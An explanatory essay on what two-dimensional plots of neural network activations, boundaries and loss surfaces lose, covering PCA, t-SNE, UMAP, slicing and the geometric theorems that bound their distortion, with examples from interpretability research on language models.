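# Two-dimensional plots of neural networks: what they lose and when they cannot verify a claim

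## What is plotted when a neural network is drawn in two dimensions

A two-dimensional plot of a neural network shows the network's internal activity, how it divides up its possible inputs, or its error as a function of its settings. Each of these has far more than two dimensions. Researchers make such plots because nobody can look at a space of 7,000 dimensions directly, and a reviewer may see a model's internals only in this form. Every such plot leaves something out, and what it leaves out depends on the object plotted and the plotting method.

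### Activation vectors

A neural network is a calculation organised in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list. The list that one layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. A list of two numbers can be drawn as a point on graph paper, and a list of three as a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 7,168 numbers is a point in a space of 7,168 dimensions. The original space is the high-dimensional space that a plot starts from. Its points can be activation vectors, inputs or settings of the network.

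The figure of 7,168 comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in a current family of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 61 layers for this model and a "hidden dimension" of 7,168, which is the length of the list of numbers that each layer takes in and puts out. Kimi K3, a model with 93 layers, has the same width according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and every layer produces a list for every token. A single token passing through DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore yields 61 × 7,168 = 437,248 numbers, while the position of a point on a two-dimensional plot gives only two. That count omits the residual stream, the running record that the model carries from layer to layer, which in this design is four times as wide as a layer's own input.

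*TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers collect these vectors. They choose a trained network and one of its layers, feed in many inputs and record the layer's response to each. The responses form a cloud of points. One input often produces many vectors, so the researcher must pick one or take an average before plotting. For example, an image network evaluates the same neuron on many overlapping patches of a picture, and a language model produces a vector at every token.

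Averaging already discards information. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), for example, the plot for each layer contains 1,000 coloured points, each an average over 30 runs. At one layer the points form ten separate clusters. If the runs vary independently, averaging 30 of them shrinks the random scatter by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30), so the averages can form ten clean clusters even if the individual runs overlap. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about its own plots, where the averages may lie near a line even when the individual tokens do not.

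### Clouds, boundaries and loss surfaces

Besides clouds of activation vectors, researchers plot the decision boundaries of classifiers, which are networks that assign each input to a class, such as "cat" or "dog". Each input is a point in a space. For example, a grey photograph of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more per class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes.

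The other thing commonly plotted is the loss, a single number that measures how badly a network performs on a set of examples. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. In a plot of the loss, each point represents a network with one setting of all its parameters, and the height or colour shows the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so its loss is a function on a space of 1.6 trillion dimensions.

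People draw a cloud differently from the predicted class and the loss because a cloud is a finite set of points, each of which must be placed on the page. The predicted class and the loss are functions, which a computer can evaluate at any point, including any point on a chosen plane.

### Projection and slice

A projection is any rule that assigns each point of the original space, or of a dataset, a position in two or three dimensions. The simplest kind, a linear projection, drops every point straight onto a plane. A slice instead plots a function or a dataset on one plane through the original space and ignores everything off that plane.

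A hollow sphere shows the difference. Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019) use it to test their slicing software in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*. Dropping the z coordinate projects the hollow sphere x² + y² + z² = 1 onto the (x, y) plane as a filled disc. Each position (x, y) inside the disc receives two points from the sphere, at heights √(1 − x² − y²) and −√(1 − x² − y²). The position (0.6, 0) receives both (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which are 1.6 units apart on a sphere 2 units across.

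The fibre of a position is the set of all original points that land on it. For the hollow sphere, the fibre of a position inside the disc has two points, and the fibre of a position on the rim has one. A solid ball would also give a filled disc, but each interior fibre would be a vertical line segment. A viewer can't tell the two shapes apart from the disc's outline. The density of dots gives a hint, because the hollow sphere puts more of them near the rim, but the viewer has to know to look for it.

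A slice through the hollow sphere at z = 0 is a circle with nothing inside, so the hollowness is obvious. But the slice omits the rest of the sphere. A slice at z = 0.9 is a smaller circle, of radius about 0.44, and a slice at z = 1.1 is empty.

Whether a slice reveals structure in the data can depend on which slice is chosen. *Hole or grain?* (2020) illustrates this with four-dimensional data with hollow regions. Flat projections hide the hollows and one slice reveals them, but another slice through the same data is uninformative.

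Slicing a dataset is also difficult because almost no data point lies exactly on a given plane. Laa and colleagues therefore include every point within a small distance of it. By their formula, about 15% of the volume of a three-dimensional ball of radius 1 lies within 0.1 of a plane through its center. In ten dimensions, the fraction within that distance is about one part in twenty million. A slice through a cloud of activation vectors in 7,168 dimensions would nearly always be blank unless it were so thick that it was hardly a slice. So researchers generally project clouds and use slices for functions such as the loss.

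The same note compares projection and slicing on the boundaries of a wine classifier, which is a support vector machine, not a neural network. With three input variables, projection hid a boundary that wrapped around one class like a ball, and slicing revealed it. With five variables, the boundary looked almost straight in projection, but slices showed it curving near the centre.

### Intrinsic dimension

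Each point on the hollow sphere has three coordinates, but an ant on the surface can move in only two independent directions. The number of independent directions in which data vary locally is their intrinsic dimension. It is two for the sphere and one for the circle in the slice. Intrinsic dimension is often far lower than the number of coordinates, which is the main reason to hope that a two-dimensional plot of a large network might be informative at all.

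Data with a low intrinsic dimension can still be too curved to fit in a two-dimensional plot. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages trace a twisting curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, because only the count varies along it. But it bends so much that capturing 95% of its spread takes six dimensions, and the researchers had to draw it as two separate three-dimensional plots.

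### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear projection that keeps as much of the data's spread as possible for a given number of dimensions. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those before it. A plot uses the first two or three components, and explained variance is the share of the total spread they hold. PCA tends to keep the broad layout of the data, but it may flatten a difference that strongly affects the model's behavior if that difference accounts for little of the spread. Some researchers keep more components than they can draw. For example, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) first estimates the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations, then sets the number of components accordingly.

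t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, largely gives up on the broad layout and tries to preserve neighbourhoods. For each point it works out which others are close in the original space, and then it shifts the dots about on the page until, as nearly as it can manage, the same points are close there. Its axes have no meaning of their own, and the gap between two distant groups is much less informative than the membership of each group. Rathore and colleagues mention an early use from 2014, in which Andrej Karpathy arranged photographs so that those with similar activation vectors sat near one another.

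UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has a similar aim but starts by linking each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space. To preserve these local connections, it then searches for a flat layout in which linked points stay together. Rathore and colleagues object that UMAP does not capture larger structures such as loops and branches. They were presenting a rival method built to find those structures, but their objection follows from UMAP's focus on local connections.

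All three methods introduce distortion. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 papers on the reliability of such plots, treats distortion as inevitable because a plane offers far less freedom to place points than the original space does.

### Exploring a model and verifying a claim about it

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveys why people visualise neural networks and identifies four motives: interpreting and explaining models, debugging and improving them, comparing them, and teaching. The most common, it reports, is to understand how a model decides and what it has learned, so that people can trust it. People with this motive use plots in several ways. A researcher may look at a plot to find a hypothesis, as Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) did in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality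 Reduction* when they saw in PCA and UMAP plots of two families of language models that two kinds of component within each layer produce clearly separate outputs. Someone else may use a plot to explain a result they already have, and a reviewer may use one to check that a network has learned the right thing, for example that it separates deer from horses.

Exploration means looking for a claim worth making about a model. If anything depends on whether the claim is true, it also needs verification, which means establishing that it holds over a stated set of inputs, with a known bound on error. Suppose the claim is that no slight change to a certain photograph alters the class that a network assigns to it. A two-dimensional slice through the 784-dimensional input space, centred on the photograph, may show one unbroken region of a single colour. That is a useful sign for exploration, and if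 it misleads, the result is a wasted experiment. It does not verify the claim, because the slice shows only changes that combine two directions, and a change that flips the class may lie outside it.

Some papers distinguish their plots from their measurements in the methods section. *Representations in Motion* (2026) uses PCA plots "only for visualization" and computes every measurement in the full activation space. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) likewise takes no clustering statistic from its PCA plots.

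### A map of characters in Llama 3.3 70B

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of using a plot to form a hypothesis and then testing it by other means. The paper studies how a language model represents the character it is playing, including the helpful Assistant that users normally meet. The researchers told three openly available models to act as 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and asked each character the same 240 questions under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. They used another language model to discard answers that were out of character. They then averaged the activation vectors over the remaining answers, at a middle layer, and ran PCA on the averages.

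Their opening figure shows the result for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the top three components. Ghosts, hermits and bards lie towards one end of the first component, and tutors, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The model's default Assistant is almost at the extreme of the consultants' end, but somewhere in the middle on the other leading components. This suggested the hypothesis that the main way the characters differ within the model is how much they resemble the Assistant.

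The plot alone is weak evidence for that. It takes 19 components to account for 70% of the variance among Llama's characters, so a plot of three leaves out more than 30%. Lu and colleagues went back to the original space and subtracted the average of the role-playing characters from the Assistant's average to get a direction, the "Assistant Axis". They then steered the models by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while a model writes. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. Steering towards it reduced the rate of harmful answers to prompts that persuade a model to play a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time.

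This evidence does not depend on the figure. It is still not verification in the sense above, because it rests on a sample of 1,100 such prompts and gives no bound for prompts outside the sample. The range of inputs also matters. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed the axis separately for 30 other languages in Qwen3-32B, one of the three models, and compared each with the English axis by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.911 for Spanish and 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain Swahili's low similarity to English.

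## What every two-dimensional picture must lose

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP distort data in different ways. Several theorems show that some distortion is unavoidable for every projection that meets their assumptions, including methods that nobody has invented yet. But the results depend heavily on those assumptions, and some of the bounds are too weak to rule out an accurate plot of a dataset of ordinary size.

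### Equidistant points

At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, as the corners of an equilateral triangle are. In three dimensions, a fourth point can be added to form a regular tetrahedron. In general, a space of d dimensions can contain at most d + 1 equidistant points, so the 7,168-dimensional space of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's layer inputs can contain 7,169.

Suppose someone draws n equidistant points in the plane. Let s be the smallest distance between two dots on the page and D the largest. In an accurate drawing the two would be equal. To see how unequal they must be, put a disc of radius s/2 around every dot. These discs don't overlap, because no two dots are closer than s. Now pick any dot. Every other dot lies within D of it, so all the small discs fit inside one large disc of radius D + s/2 around it. The total area of the small discs can't exceed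 the area of the large one:

n · π(s/2)² ≤ π(D + s/2)²

Dividing by π and taking square roots gives √n · s/2 ≤ D + s/2, and therefore

D/s ≥ (√n − 1)/2

For 10,000 points the right-hand side is 49.5, so some pair of dots must be at least 49.5 times as far apart as some other pair, although the two distances are equal in the original space. In a square grid of 100 by 100 dots, the largest distance is about 140 times the smallest, so the bound is within a factor of three of what a drawing can achieve. In a three-dimensional plot, the same argument with balls gives (∛n − 1)/2, or about 10 for 10,000 points.

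The ratio of 49.5 holds for any 10,000 points, equidistant or not, because the derivation uses only the dots on the page. Real activation vectors are never exactly equidistant, and 10,000 equidistant points would need 9,999 dimensions. The plot misleads whenever the original distances are much more alike than that ratio. For example, if 10,000 points are chosen at random on a sphere of radius 1 in 7,168 dimensions, every distance between them is almost certainly within about 4% of √2.

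The bound concerns only the most extreme pairs, so most of the picture might still be accurate. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) gives a result that covers nearly all the points. It applies to n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, where n is at most 2^d, so 10,000 points require at least 14 dimensions. Any projection places the points within a disc of some radius B. As n and d grow, it becomes almost certain that nearly every point lands within 3Bg/√n of another point that is at least 0.2 away from it on the sphere, where g may grow as slowly as one likes. The share of points that are exceptions is of order 1/g².

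The proof relies on high-dimensional spheres having so much room that random points on them almost never fall within 0.2 of one another. Li and Mossel then divide the plot into a grid with fewer cells than there are points. On a plot 20 cm square, for example, a grid of 4 mm cells has 2,500 cells. With 10,000 points, at most 2,500 can have a cell to themselves, so at least 7,500 must share one. Each of these lies within 6 mm of another dot, though their original points are at least 0.2 apart. Two-dimensional data would not cause this problem because, by the area argument above, a flat disc of radius 1 has room for at most 121 points that are all at least 0.2 apart.

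The result is weaker than it may sound, because every pair in this dataset counts as far apart, even a point and its nearest neighbor. So the nearest dot on the page may well represent the nearest point on the sphere. The plot is wrong in making the two look close compared with the other points.

### Precision and recall

People read such plots mostly by looking at which dots are near each other. *Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections* (Lui, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studies this kind of reading with two measures from information retrieval. For a search engine, precision is the share of results that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that appear in the results.

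Both measures can be applied to a plot one point at a time. A point's true neighbours are those within a chosen radius of it in the original space, and a disc drawn around its dot marks its neighbours on the page. Precision is the share of dots in the disc that are true neighbours, and recall is the share of true neighbours that land in the disc. If a point has 50 true neighbours and its disc contains 100 dots, 20 of them true neighbours, precision is 20% and recall is 40%. The 80 false neighbours lower precision, and the 30 missed neighbours lower recall. Lui and colleagues measure the shares by volume because they treat the data as a continuous region instead of a finite set of points.

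They call precision perfect at a point if, for every true neighbourhood of the point, however small, some disc around its dot contains only points from that neighbourhood. They call recall perfect if every disc around the dot, however small, contains all of some true neighbourhood. Their first theorem is that if the data has a higher intrinsic dimension than the plot, no projection can have both perfect precision and perfect recall throughout any region, however small.

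The reason is topological. Perfect recall amounts to continuity, meaning that the projection never tears the data apart. For a continuous projection, perfect precision amounts to never putting two points at the same position. A projection with both would flatten a solid region into the plane without tearing or overlap, which is impossible. For example, pressing a loaf of bread flat brings crumbs from the top and bottom together, so they become false neighbours. Cutting the loaf into thin slices and laying them side by side avoids most of that, but separates crumbs on either side of each cut, so they become missed neighbours.

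The theorem does not apply directly to a finite dataset, because a plot can always keep a finite number of points separate. Lui and colleagues leave a corresponding theory for finite sets as an open problem.

It also doesn't show how bad the errors are, and they can be severe even in a simple case. Suppose data is spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions, and we plot the first two coordinates. We count a point as a true neighbour of the centre if it lies within 0.1 of the centre in the original ten dimensions, and we look at the disc of radius 0.1 around the centre's dot on the plot.

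The true neighbourhood is a ten-dimensional ball of radius 0.1. A ten-dimensional ball of radius 1 has volume π⁵/120, and volume grows with the tenth power of the radius, so the neighbourhood has volume (π⁵/120) × 10⁻¹⁰. This projection never lengthens a distance, so the whole neighbourhood lands in the disc and recall is 100%.

But a great deal else lands in the disc too. A point gets there whenever its first two coordinates are small, whatever the other eight are. Those eight can range over almost the whole of an eight-dimensional ball of radius 1, which has volume π⁴/24. Multiplying by the area of the disc gives a total volume of about (π × 0.01) × (π⁴/24). Precision is the first volume divided by the second:

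(π⁵/120 × 10⁻¹⁰) / (π⁵/24 × 10⁻²) = (24/120) × 10⁻⁸ = 0.2 × 10⁻⁸

Two in a billion of the points in the disc are true neighbours. More than half of the others lie over 0.9 from the centre, close to the surface of the ball. Zooming in hardly helps, since precision rises only to 10⁻⁸ as the disc shrinks to nothing.

The figure is so extreme partly because a radius of 0.1 is tiny in ten dimensions. Only one point in ten billion lies that close to the centre, so in a dataset of 10,000 the centre would have no true neighbours. A radius of 0.5 is more realistic and gives the centre about ten true neighbours. The disc of radius 0.1 then contains about 490 dots, of which about two are true neighbours.

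Perhaps a cleverer projection could do better than simply dropping eight coordinates. Lui and colleagues' second theorem limits how much better. Suppose the data fill a ball of radius R in k dimensions, and a continuous projection to the plane stretches no distance by more than a factor L. Let r be the radius of the true neighbourhood and q the radius of the disc on the page. Then there is some position in the plot where precision is at most about

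(2/k) × (r/R)^(k−2) × (rL/q)²

The approximation improves as q gets smaller. With k = 10, R = L = 1 and r = q = 0.1, the formula again gives 0.2 × 10⁻⁸. The middle factor matters most because, with r smaller than R, it shrinks exponentially as k grows.

The proof relies on a geometric fact called the waist inequality. Any continuous projection of a k-dimensional ball to the plane has at least one fibre as large as a (k − 2)-dimensional ball of the same radius. Dropping all but two coordinates produces a fibre of exactly this size at the centre. Bending or folding the data may move the largest fibre elsewhere, but some fibre will still be at least this large.

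This guarantees that at least one position is bad, but not that most are. Lui and colleagues point to a counterexample to the stronger claim, a continuous projection in which many of the fibres are small. But they prove a weaker version of the bound that holds for most points when the projection is a neural network of a certain form and the neighbourhoods are small.

Precision counts false neighbours but doesn't measure how far away they are. The same paper therefore also bounds the Wasserstein distance, which here is the root-mean-square distance that the contents of the disc would have to move to match the true neighbourhood. In the ten-dimensional example, where the ball has radius 1, the bound is about 0.6 at some position.

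A projection with perfect precision and recall does exist if the plot has at least twice as many dimensions as the data's intrinsic dimension. For a two-dimensional plot, this result covers only curves, such as the twisting curve of character counts that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One could lay that curve out along a straight line without tearing it or putting two parts in the same place, but its twists would no longer be visible.

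### Keeping only the neighbours

*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) sets a weaker requirement, which ignores the original distances and uses only a list of which pairs of points are neighbours. A plot preserves the list if, for some distance r, neighbours are less than r apart on the page and all other pairs are at least αr apart. When α is 1, a reader could recover the whole list by measuring distances on the plot. When α is below 1, the two allowed ranges overlap, so the requirement is looser.

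Equidistant points are hard to draw with the right distances but easy to draw by this standard. Either all of them are neighbours and can share one position, or none are and they can be spaced evenly along a line.

Other arrangements cannot be drawn correctly in two dimensions even though they have very few points. Suppose a point in three-dimensional space has six others around it, one above, one below, and one on each of the four sides, all at distance 1. Any two of the six are at least √2, or about 1.41, apart. If "neighbour" means closer than 1.2, the central point has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. In a plot with α = 1, all six dots would have to lie less than r from the central dot. At least two of them would then lie in directions no more than 60 degrees apart. Those two would be less than r from each other, so any such plot would wrongly show them as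 neighbours.

Snoeck and colleagues' main theorem extends this kind of crowding to large datasets. For n of at least 82, and for all but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of the possible neighbour lists on n points, the number of dimensions needed is at least

(log₂ n − 2) / (2 log₂(8/α))

The theorem applies to plots in any space with a notion of distance, so it uses a general definition of dimension. A space's doubling dimension is the smallest whole number d such that 2^d balls of half the radius can cover any ball. The plane has doubling dimension 3, because eight discs of half the radius can cover a disc but four can't.

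The constants make this bound weak at ordinary dataset sizes, although the paper presents it as a formidable barrier for existing visualisation methods. With α = 1 the bound is (log₂ n − 2)/6, which exceeds 3 only for more than 2²⁰ points, or about a million. For 10,000 points it is 1.9, so the theorem doesn't exclude a perfect two-dimensional plot.

A much stronger result holds for ordinary Euclidean space, where distances behave as they do on paper. Snoeck and colleagues cite a 1989 theorem by Reiterman and colleagues, which shows that if α is 1, most neighbour lists on n points need at least n/15 dimensions. For 10,000 points, that is 667 dimensions. The theorem applies from 37 points upwards, where the bound is already above two, so most neighbour lists of that size or larger cannot fit in the plane.

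However, "most neighbour lists" means most of the lists produced by tossing a coin for every pair of points. In such a list, each of 10,000 points has about 5,000 random neighbours. A researcher would more likely count only the ten or so nearest points as neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues give a separate bound for lists in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. With ten neighbours each, 10,000 points need at least 1.5 dimensions by this bound, and it rules out two dimensions only at roughly 50 million points. The n/15 bound doesn't apply to these lists, because the same paper proves that the number of dimensions they need grows only with the logarithm of n.

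Clusters weaken the bound too. If the points form clusters of equal size and all the points in a cluster are neighbours of one another, then for α = 1 the bound depends only on the number of clusters, and it rules out two dimensions only if there are more than 1,024 clusters. For α above 1, which is a stricter requirement, the bound again grows with log n, however clear the clusters are.

For the neighbour lists that researchers use, then, the seven-point example is stronger evidence than the general theorems. It shows that no flat plot can be perfect for data that contain such an arrangement, but not what share of the neighbours a good plot could get right, which Snoeck and colleagues name as an open question.

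### How many dimensions would be enough

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, gives a number of dimensions that is always enough to keep all the distances among n points nearly right. For a permitted error ε, that number is proportional to (log n)/ε², however many dimensions the data had originally. A linear projection chosen at random will do.

A common version of the lemma requires at least

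4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

dimensions, where ln is the natural logarithm. The function scikit-learn's *sklearn.random_projection.johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, part of a widely used Python library, returns 7,894 dimensions for 10,000 points and an error of 10%. With an error of 50% the formula gives 442. The guarantee, as scikit-learn states it, is about squared distances. An error of 10% there is about 5% in the distance itself, and an error of 50% lets a distance shrink to 71% of its true value or grow to 122%.

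Both figures are far above two. At 10%, the lemma doesn't help with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because it calls for more dimensions than the 7,168 the model's vectors already have. Even as ε approaches 100%, the formula gives 221 dimensions.

Under the standard random projection to a plane, the ratio of a pair's drawn squared distance to its true squared distance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. On average, about 7% of pairs are drawn with a squared distance within 10% of the true value, and 38% within 50%. Slightly more than one pair in ten is drawn at less than a third of its true distance. PCA fits its plane to the data, so it may preserve distances much better.

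The lemma gives a sufficient number of dimensions. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that over almost the full range of ε, some sets of n points need a number of dimensions of order (log n)/ε² under any method, linear or not. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that for all values of n and ε, the number needed in the worst case is proportional to log(2 + ε²n)/ε², unless the number of original dimensions or n − 1 is smaller. Linear projections achieve this bound. For 10,000 points and an error of 10%, the new logarithm is half the old one (4.6 instead of 9.2), but the constant of proportionality is unknown, so the result doesn't give a specific lower number to replace the 7,894.

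Jain draws a further consequence that applies to any way of storing vectors, including plots. Storing n vectors of length at most 1 so that every inner product (a measure of how far two vectors point the same way) can be recovered to within ε takes, in the worst case, a number of bits proportional to n · log(2 + ε²n)/ε². With 10,000 vectors and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 460 bits per vector, times an unknown constant. The position of a dot in an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels carries about 20 bits. Unless the constant is very small, no arrangement of dots can record these inner products.

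### The objection from low intrinsic dimension

All these lower bounds concern worst cases, random points or evenly filled balls. Real activation vectors might be much simpler. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) notes that restricting the data can get around the lower bounds, and that in some versions of the lemma the dimension depends on statistical properties of the dataset.

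Published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of language models' activations are low. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) mostly finds values between 5 and 38 in models with widths of 768 to 4,096. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models, or 1% to 3% of the width. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds that estimates peak in the middle layers and are always orders of magnitude below the width, which is over 3,500 in the models it studies.

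If these estimates are right, they weaken the bounds that depend on the width. But Lui and colleagues' bound depends on the intrinsic dimension, and 20 is still far more than two. The table applies the earlier calculation to evenly filled balls of other dimensions. It gives the precision at the centre when the true neighbourhood and the disc on the page have the same radius.

| Intrinsic dimension | Precision, radius 0.1 | Precision, radius 0.5 |
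|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 6% |
| 10 | 2 in a billion | 0.13% |
| 20 | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |

Even at five dimensions, the bottom of the published range, and with a neighbourhood half as wide as the dataset, 94% of the dots in the disc are false neighbours. A plot can also fail when the data's intrinsic dimension is two, because the data may curve round and close up. The surface of a sphere is two-dimensional, but by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem every continuous projection of it to the plane puts some pair of diametrically opposite points at the same position.

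The estimates of intrinsic dimension may also be too low. Most are calculated from the distances between each point and its few nearest neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested two common estimators of this type on data of known dimension. Both underestimated it, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased.

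Schulte and Rügamer argue that such estimates also fail to show whether the dimension rises or falls from layer to layer. Almost every kind of layer in a neural network can stretch distances by only a limited factor, so it can't increase the intrinsic dimension of the data, just as crumpling a sheet of paper leaves it two-dimensional. Yet the estimates typically rise over the early layers, including in the three language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested, so they can't be tracking the true intrinsic dimension. A published estimate of 20 is therefore poor evidence that 20 directions are enough, let alone two.

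A better version of the objection is that a two-dimensional plot of nearly flat data can be accurate, whatever the data's intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension doesn't measure how far the data extend in each direction. The balls in the table extend equally in all directions, but real activations usually don't. Suppose ten-dimensional data extend to a distance of 1 from the centre in the two plotted directions, but only to 0.05 in the space of the other eight. Then every point plotted within 0.08 of the centre is truly within 0.1 of it, so precision is 100%.

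### The objection that pictures should leave things out

Another reply to the theorems is that a plot needn't preserve every detail of the data, because basic structures such as local neighbourhoods are enough for most exploration. Snoeck and colleagues describe this as the usual justification for such extreme reduction. Ten thousand activation vectors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro contain about 72 million numbers, and a plot is meant to spare people from reading them.

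That is a good defence of losing information in general, but a weak one of these particular losses. Lui and colleagues' theorems are about local neighbourhoods, and the plot in the seven-point example gets those neighbourhoods wrong. The defence works better for coarser structure. Well-separated clusters can stay separate on the page even if the plot scrambles the neighbours inside each one, and there are proofs of this for t-SNE under certain conditions.

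Reducing dimensions works best when someone chooses what to keep with a specific question in mind. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis reduces each character in Llama 3.3 70B to a single number, its position along one direction, and discards almost everything else about the character. A plot of these numbers is still enough to determine whether the default Assistant lies further along that direction than all 275 characters. But determining whether the model represents ghosts and bards in similar ways requires more information, because two characters can have the same position on the axis and differ in every other direction.

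## Explained variance and what a principal component plot leaves out

Lu and colleagues chose which direction to keep based on the question they wanted to answer. PCA always picks the directions along which the data vary most, whatever question the plot is meant to answer. Papers usually report the result as a percentage, such as "the first two components explain 80% of the variance". This percentage measures only how much of the data's total variance lies along those components.

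### The formula and its guarantee

Take n activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of d numbers, and let x̄ be their average. For any direction u of length 1, the variance of the data along u is

(1/n) · Σᵢ (u · (xᵢ − x̄))²

where u · (xᵢ − x̄) is the distance of xᵢ from the average, measured along u. The first principal component is the direction that makes this quantity as large as possible. Write λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d for the variances along all the components in order. They add up to the total variance, which is the average squared distance of the points from x̄. The explained variance of a two-dimensional plot is

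(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

Each point's displacement from x̄ splits into a part within the plotted plane and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem the squares of the two lengths add up, so averaging over all the points gives

average squared distance from the plane = (1 − explained variance) × total variance

The left-hand side is also called the reconstruction error. It is the average squared error someone would make if they had only the plot, knew where its plane lies, and guessed that each original point sits exactly on that plane. No other plane gives a smaller error, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, from which *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) derives PCA's objective. Explained variance is also the average squared distance between pairs of points in the plot, divided by the average squared distance between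 pairs in the original space.

Explained variance is an average over all the points, so it gives little information about how far any single point lies from the plane. Suppose a plot of 10,000 points has an explained variance of 99%. The missing 1% could come almost entirely from one point, whose squared distance from the plane would be about 1% × 10,000 = 100 times the total variance. That point would lie about ten times as far from the plane as a typical point lies from the centre, and its dot could still appear in the middle of the plot.

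Explained variance limits how far apart the averages of two groups can be in the directions a plot leaves out. If two classes are equally common and the unplotted variance is U, the unplotted part of the gap between their averages is at most 2√U, because a wider gap would by itself create more variance than U. But this only limits distance, and a network may depend on very small distances. Explained variance is calculated from the activations alone, without the weights by which the next layer multiplies them, and those weights can be huge for a direction with little variance and zero for a direction with a lot.

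### A difference that the plot misses

Suppose a layer has 200 dimensions, and a model's activation vectors there belong to two equally common classes, such as prompts that it will answer and prompts that it will refuse. All the coordinates vary independently. Two of them have variance 400 and have nothing to do with the class, and another 197 have variance 1 and are equally irrelevant. The last coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its variance is 1 + 0.04 = 1.04. The total variance is

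2 × 400 + 197 × 1 + 1.04 = 998.04

A PCA plot shows the two coordinates that each have variance 400, which together explain 800/998.04, or 80%, of the variance. In this plot, the two classes overlap in the same round cloud. The coordinate that separates them holds only 0.1% of the variance, but its sign gives the correct class unless the noise exceeds five standard deviations in the wrong direction. For normally distributed noise, that happens about once in 3.5 million cases. The next layer could extract the class from this coordinate with a single weight.

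The limit of 2√U is too loose to help here. The unplotted variance U is 198, so the plot could leave out a gap of up to 28, but the actual gap is 2.

Looking at later components doesn't help much either. The last coordinate has a true variance of 1.04, only slightly more than the 197 ordinary ones. With 10,000 points, chance alone spreads the measured variances of the unplotted components from about 0.74 to 1.30, so PCA can't pick that coordinate out. By a standard result on random matrices, a component would start to line up with it only beyond about 124,000 points. Someone who knows each point's class can find the direction with far less data by fitting a linear classifier.

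### Simple features tend to get more variance

The example is artificial, but trained networks can behave similarly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on tasks where they knew exactly which features mattered. In one experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to give an easy answer, the value of one input, and a hard answer, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It gave both answers perfectly on inputs it had not seen in training.

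The final layer computes both answers from the second-to-last layer in the same way. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the second-to-last layer and the hard feature for only about 5%. A plot of the top two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed together in each cluster. A viewer could easily conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

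To check that the network used both features, the researchers measured how its activations shift when each feature changes, then added or subtracted that shift. Moving the activations along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answer on every input and left the easy answer unchanged, unless the shift was extremely large. The network needed at least its top four components to do better than chance on the hard answer, but only the top two for a perfect score on the easy one. When the researchers trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved to later components. With enough easy features, it also became difficult to find in t-SNE plots.

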